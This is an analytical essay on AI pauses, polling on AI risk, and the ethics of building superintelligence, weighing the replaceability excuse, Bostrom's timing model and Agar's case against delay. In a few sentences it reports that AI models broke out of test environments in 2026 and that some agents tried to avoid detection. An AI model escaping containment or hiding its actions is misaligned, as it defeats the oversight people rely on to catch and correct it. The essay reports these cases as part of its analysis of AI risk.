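For several years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, 38 per cent of about 11,000 adults were more concerned. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent, in a sample of similar size. This rise coincided with both the first warnings and the arrival of ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much the warnings contributed. In June 2025, after two more years of warnings, the figure was little changed, at 50 per cent of about 5,000 adults.

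Polls have found majority support for a pause, but the size of the majority depends on the wording. Soon after the 2023 letter, the polling company YouGov asked several versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI research, and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 adults a more neutrally worded question, and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

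In a poll the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence under some condition and people who never would. But the margin of error is about two percentage points, and a gap this large is unlikely to come from chance or a slightly slanted question.

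Data centres have aroused much stronger feelings. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites from around the time of Coxon's resignation, 64 per cent said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices. Other polls put opposition to a local data centre at 71 per cent or more. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Few people object to a data centre because they fear a machine successor, but their complaints about electricity bills may have delayed more AI hardware than all the open letters combined.

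AI companies tried to influence the November 2026 elections well in advance. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reports that executives and investors put more than $100 million into a campaign group. The spending seems to have had little effect. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, although AI probably decided few votes outside some local contests. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

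### What caused the changes

Several causes overlap in most of these cases. The table gives the most immediate one and what earlier argument seems to have added.

| Change | Immediate cause | What earlier argument added |
|---|---|---|
| Summits and safety institutes, 2023 | Fear of harm | Nearly everything, since there had been no disaster |
| OpenAI's August pause | An incident and a test result | The danger level that the test measured |
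| OpenAI's September pause | An incident | Perhaps a greater willingness to stop |
| White House accord | Politics, after the summer's incidents | Ideas such as outside audits |
| State laws | Politics | The content of the rules, and experts to defend them |
| Government money for LawZero | Fear of harm | The case for a different kind of AI |
| Blocked data centres | Local politics, largely over electricity bills | Very little |

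Moral argument in the narrow sense was not the immediate cause of any of the changes. If someone proved that superintelligence would be perfectly safe, most of the reasons for these changes would disappear, though the complaints about data centres would remain. People who think it would be wrong to create even a harmless successor to humanity have had very little effect so far.

Yet the fear is partly moral. Coxon accused companies of gambling with *other people's* lives, and Bengio told staff that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Both claims are about what one group may do to everybody else without asking. Hubinger's estimate alone doesn't lead to a pause, because a person could accept it and still want to continue if the possible benefits seemed large enough.

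### Whether development slowed

The sceptic's reading is that the companies added safeguards and kept building. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether. If a delay of *d* months simply pushes back progress that doubles every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can manage at any later date is

2^(−*d*/3.6)

of what it would otherwise have been. For 25 days this is about 85 per cent, so the tasks would be about 15 per cent shorter. The six months that the 2023 letter asked for would, at today's pace, make them about 69 per cent shorter. The real effect of OpenAI's pauses is uncertain. It could be smaller, because its staff continued other research, or larger, because its biggest planned run was on hold for longer. And this is only one company. By METR's estimate, Anthropic was speeding up.

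Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes companies going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause. A sceptic can add that safeguards make it easier to continue, since a company with better monitoring can better answer calls to stop. Limits have also changed as models reached them. OpenAI's original 2023 safety rules allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In September 2026, it released a model with critical hacking abilities, using protections it considered sufficient.

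People who think moral argument can restrain technology reply that someone had to prepare the response before the incidents happened. OpenAI's safety rules date mostly from 2023, when, as Axios points out, many of the dangers they covered were still theoretical. Because people had argued about those dangers, OpenAI had already defined a "critical" level of hacking ability by the time Astra approached it, and had staff who knew how to test for it. A company that had never heard those arguments might have fixed the security hole and restarted training immediately.

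Anthropic was known as the more cautious company, and its staff had discussed extinction at least as openly as OpenAI's, but OpenAI, not Anthropic, paused its training in August. OpenAI had also had the worse accident, which Benton thinks was partly luck. Two companies are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that incidents had more effect than earlier argument on whether a company paused, and that argument mattered more for what it did during the pause.

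## Whether inevitability would excuse the builders

Even if superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, it does not follow that people may build it, let alone that they should. In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean separates three ideas that the AI industry tends to conflate: that you can't stop AI, that you shouldn't stop it, and that you should make and spread it as fast as you can. She compares AI with death. Nearly everyone accepts that death is inevitable, yet people postpone it when they can, and only a monster would conclude that we should have as much of it as possible.

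Builders therefore need a further argument to get from the forecast to the permission, and most of them use a replaceability argument. In full, it runs like this:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not this developer takes part.
2. If the developer abstains, a replacement will do the same work just as soon and no more carefully.
3. The developer's work will not make rivals go faster or take more risks.
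4. So taking part makes the outcome no worse.
5. People may do something that makes the outcome no worse, even if it would be better if nobody did it.
6. So the developer may take part.

Inevitability supports only the first premise, that the machines would be built without this developer. To show that it should take part, the developer also has to show that its replacement would do worse. The developer can be a single researcher, a company or a country, and a premise may be true of one and false of another.

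### Would a replacement do the same?

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the most careful version of the reasoning behind the second premise. In his example, a doctor called Sophie saves ten lives a week for a charity. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less good, who would have saved nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm, so an engineer at an oil company adds little to global warming if an equally good engineer would otherwise have taken the job.

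This is plausible where many similar people apply for each post. It is much less plausible at the top of AI research, where companies offer enormous salaries because they think hardly anyone else can do the work. A researcher can't sensibly accept such an offer and also claim to be easily replaceable. And if a laboratory replaces a researcher by hiring from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy, so the field has one fewer researcher unless the chain of hiring ends with a newcomer.

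Companies are harder to replace than most of their employees. If the leading company closed, much of its staff and money would move to its competitors, but a competitor six months behind would still need time to catch up.

MacAskill's best historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another owner would have. The case therefore supports people who join an AI company to slow dangerous work down or make it safer, but not people who join and work as hard as they can. MacAskill also warns that people who take morally doubtful jobs for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing.

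### Does taking part speed up rivals?

The third premise is probably false for any company near the frontier. A company that releases a better model shows its rivals what is possible, gives their investors a reason to spend more, and trains staff who may later join those rivals. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. Several of OpenAI's senior staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because they worried about safety at OpenAI. Both groups wanted to provide a more careful alternative, but they also added strong competitors to the race. This probably sped it up, though nobody can say by how much.

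People still argue about whether Anthropic promised not to push AI capabilities forward. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls that many employees denied the company had ever made such a promise. They told the critic to hold it instead to its written safety policy, which they described as an explicit commitment and which Anthropic has since rewritten.

### May one do wrong because someone else would?

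Even if taking part changed nothing, the fifth premise would need a defence. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of an English paper on this excuse, describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that otherwise someone else will do it.

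Bernard Williams reached different conclusions about two imagined cases in which refusing to do harm would lead to more harm. In one, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. In the other, a chemist called George is offered a job making chemical weapons, which a keener chemist will take if he refuses. Williams thought George's deepest commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse, even though the keener chemist would produce more weapons.

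MacAskill accepts that George may be right to refuse, but thinks many people in morally doubtful jobs are more like Jim, because they make some people better off and nobody worse off. An AI developer can use this defence only if the second and third premises are true. If the developer's work makes a disaster more likely, it makes the possible victims worse off, and the comparison with Jim fails.

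Other reasons to refuse do not depend on the direct effect of one person's work. Glover discusses what course notes from Pomona College (2021) call spirals, in which one person's choice influences other people's. A party that always loses will collapse if its supporters all stay at home, so voting for it is less pointless than it may seem. Yoshua Bengio's appeal to staff to leave AI companies could work this way if each departure made the next easier. The notes also describe an argument from fairness, that it can be wrong not to do your share even when your share makes no difference.

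Accepting this excuse could also leave nobody to blame. Suppose ten companies each build a dangerous machine, and each can truthfully say that the other nine would have built it anyway. If that excused one company, it would excuse them all, even though all ten acted on purpose. We don't usually reason like this. If two people separately put a fatal dose of poison in the same drink, both are guilty, although either dose would have been enough. A willing replacement reduces what a refusal can achieve, but it doesn't make the act innocent.

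Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* attributes the excuse's appeal partly to wishful thinking and self-interest, since we mostly hear it from people who would lose something by abstaining.

### The careful developer's reply

Builders can defend themselves better by claiming to improve the outcome than by claiming not to affect it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the clearest version of this defence. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

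GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, identifies this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the company's main justification for dropping its earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says it had hoped that the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models became this capable, and that governments would help to coordinate safeguards. It concedes that only parts of its plan worked out. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026).

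The reply is serious, because a careful company that gives up its place can make things worse. But it depends on a forecast, and Anthropic itself writes that the situation in which a lone pause backfires "has not yet arisen". Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. If three companies each stay in the race because they think they are safer than the other two, at least two of them are wrong.

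### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the considerations trade off. Suppose that one company's work brings superintelligence forward by six months, after allowing for what its rivals would have done without it. Suppose also that each year of safety research cuts the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by two percentage points. The company's work then leaves half a year less for that research, which raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point.

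Greater care could make up for this. Let *q* be the chance that this company is the first to build superintelligence, and *c* the number of points by which its machine would be safer than the one a rival would have built. Let *r* be the number of points by which its safety research lowers the risk whoever is first. Taking part reduces the risk overall only if

*q* × *c* + *r* > 1.

| Chance that the company is first | Safety advantage needed to break even if rivals learn nothing from it (*r* = 0) | Safety advantage needed if its research also helps everyone (*r* = 0.5) |
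|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 25% | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 5 points |

A company that is unlikely to come first therefore needs a very large advantage, or has to help its rivals become safer. It can help them by publishing its safety methods while keeping secret the methods that make models more powerful. But *r* should include only research that the company could not have done without building frontier models, because it could do the rest without speeding anything up.

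The lives saved by earlier cures could also offset the risk of haste. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence ended all these deaths immediately, having it six months sooner would save about 31 million people. But if those six months of haste added one percentage point to the risk of a disaster that kills all 8.3 billion people, the expected loss would be 83 million, more than twice the number saved. Haste would save more lives than it lost only if a year of safety research cut the risk by less than about three quarters of a percentage point.

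Bostrom is much more favourable to speed. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a risky operation. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he estimates that a cure for ageing would raise this to about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but a company deciding whether to hurry could also launch later.

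Bostrom then models the timing and generally finds that waiting is worthwhile for a few years at most. But he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, because people have 40 years left on average. Most deaths happen in old age, so the actual figure is closer to one in 130. For short delays, his assumption makes waiting look more than three times as deadly as it is. It would reverse the result in the worked example, because about 104 million people would appear to die during a six-month delay.

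All these sums leave out future generations, who would never be born if disaster struck. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, and wrote in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper does not take the moral view he would endorse all things considered. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the omission reckless in a paper that policymakers may read. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a heart patient choosing an operation, a company that builds superintelligence chooses for everybody. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

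### What people learn by doing and by waiting

The worked example assumes that safety improves steadily with time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use a mathematical model to study where the knowledge behind such improvement comes from. In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A firm decides in each period how far to scale the technology up, and can never scale it back down. People learn about the technology *by doing*, because a larger scale reveals effects that a smaller one did not, and *by waiting*, because some effects take time to appear. Scaling up risks locking in a harmful technology, while waiting delays the gains from a beneficial one.

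Nobody can undo the scaling, but a society that holds back this year can still go ahead next year. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*. In a made-up example simpler than their model, a technology is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80 over its lifetime, and each year of waiting removes a tenth of that gain or loss.

| Situation | Expected value of scaling up now | Expected value of waiting a year |
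|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful | 10 | 45 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 10 | 9 |
| A year's use or a year's wait reveals it, and people can withdraw the technology | 46 | 45 |

In the first row, people who wait go ahead only if the news is good, so they get half of 90. In the second row, they face the same gamble a year later. In the third, they can start immediately and stop after a year if things go badly, so starting is slightly better. Moving quickly therefore makes sense when people would learn little by waiting, or when they can reverse their mistakes. It also makes sense when the benefits are urgent and the likely harm is small.

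Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, in which the regulator caps how far a firm may scale up the technology by each date and adjusts the cap as it learns. They assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society is, because it captures much of the gain or bears little of the harm. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. Such a firm will stay below the cap only if it has seen something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and in either case its caution also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. If the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This is useful because companies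 in the field have loosened their own limits when they reached them.

Waiting has a second advantage if people use the time to build defences, such as vaccines, laws or better methods of controlling AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when such defences can make a harmful technology safe.

They do not think the model justified the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The proposal now seems premature to them because more powerful models have not done significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in early June 2026, and the following month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. An adaptive cap would presumably have tightened in response. Their judgement also relies on hindsight, and scaling up may have been a bad gamble even if it turned out well.

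The model has only one firm and a regulator whose cap always holds, so it can't show whether a cap on AI would be enforceable. But it suggests an answer to the replaceability argument. If the same cap binds every developer, nobody can justify exceeding it by saying that someone else would.

### Agar's case against delay

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that delay is unnecessary because it would only postpone the solution along with the problem. He separates unsolved technical problems into two groups. The first contains problems that engineers have good reason to expect to solve by continuing their current work, such as making a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres. The second contains problems like travelling back in time to capture a live *Tyrannosaurus*, which nobody has reason to prepare for. Agar puts controlling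 superintelligence in the first group because he expects progress in AI to supply the answer.

Agar expects this because the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it could not plan a trip there. Agar thinks the first machines with goals of their own will also be clumsy. If a machine that studies cancer decides to give people the disease, it will probably reveal this by recommending sunbeds and tobacco, and programmers can then correct it. They can teach later machines to behave well, as parents teach children, and many such machines would restrain one another.

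The accidents of 2026 partly support Agar, because people noticed what the models were doing and stopped them. But some of the agents had tried to avoid detection, which suggests that the clumsy period may not last long. His comparison with batteries has a more basic weakness, which is that a method of controlling superintelligence has to be found before superintelligence is built. Engineers can make a thousand bad batteries before they make a good one, and it doesn't matter when they succeed. A trend in AI research may be a good reason to expect a solution eventually, but it is a much weaker reason to expect one in time.

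Agar accepts that AI research raises the risk of extinction from zero to something low. He thinks the benefits justify the added risk, just as the benefits of exercise can justify a morning jog that slightly raises the chance of a heart attack. Häggström's point about consent applies here too, since joggers risk only their own lives.

Bostrom's proposal draws on both sides. He agrees with Agar that researchers will learn fastest once they have the real system to study, so he often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before using it widely. This would work only if someone could enforce a pause just when the product was most valuable. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again, or push the work into secret military programmes. Chips and methods might also keep improving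 in the meantime, so that AI advanced suddenly once the pause ended.

### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Whether someone else will build superintelligence depends partly on what today's builders say and do, though builders who predict it usually treat it as a fact about other people. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives a historical example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, so fear of a race helped produce the weapon even though there was hardly a race. Einstein later deeply regretted signing. The fear was reasonable in 1939, when nobody outside Germany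 could be sure what its physicists were doing, but that uncertainty was also a reason to keep checking.

Dean argues that the AI industry's claim of inevitability works in a similar way. Companies raise money by calling AI inevitable and could not build it without that money, so she concludes that it is less inevitable than they say. She considers "if we don't, someone else will" part of the same sales pitch.

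Suppose that a technology has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within some period if nobody believes it is inevitable, and a 90 per cent chance if everybody does. If everybody believes it, their forecast will probably prove correct, but it doesn't excuse them, because their own belief accounts for most of the probability. This doesn't mean that people could stop AI just by ceasing to believe it is inevitable. Rivals would still want the profits and military advantages, which may be why the chance in the example is still 20 per cent when nobody holds the belief.

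### Why the belief appeals, and who gains from it

Dean suggests that people crave certainty after decades of shocks, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis and covid, and that technological determinism offers them some. The belief leads people who dislike AI to think that resistance is useless, and people who are building it to think that their project is realistic and worth any risk. Dean thinks that determinism rests less on a theory of technology than on a bleak view of human nature, in which the strong always take whatever power they can get.

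O'Sullivan, writing in December 2025, concentrates on who gains. He thinks the usual forecast, of human-level AI within five to 20 years, is close enough to justify huge investments now but far enough off that nobody can be held accountable for it yet. Executives who warn of the danger can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to manage it. If the promised breakthroughs come, the companies and their investors will keep the profits, and if they don't, the public will bear much of the cost. Other kinds of AI research lose money and talent to the pursuit of human-level AI, which narrows the possible futures toward the predicted one.

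These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that comes with a request for money or, like the one by Mechanize's founders, with a job advertisement, but they are not reasons to think it false. If a company would call superintelligence inevitable whether or not it was, its claim is no evidence either way, and we should look for evidence from people who have less to gain. Some of that evidence supports the companies, at least on how soon such machines might arrive, including METR's measurements and the warning from Jacob Coxon, who had given up his shares in Anthropic.
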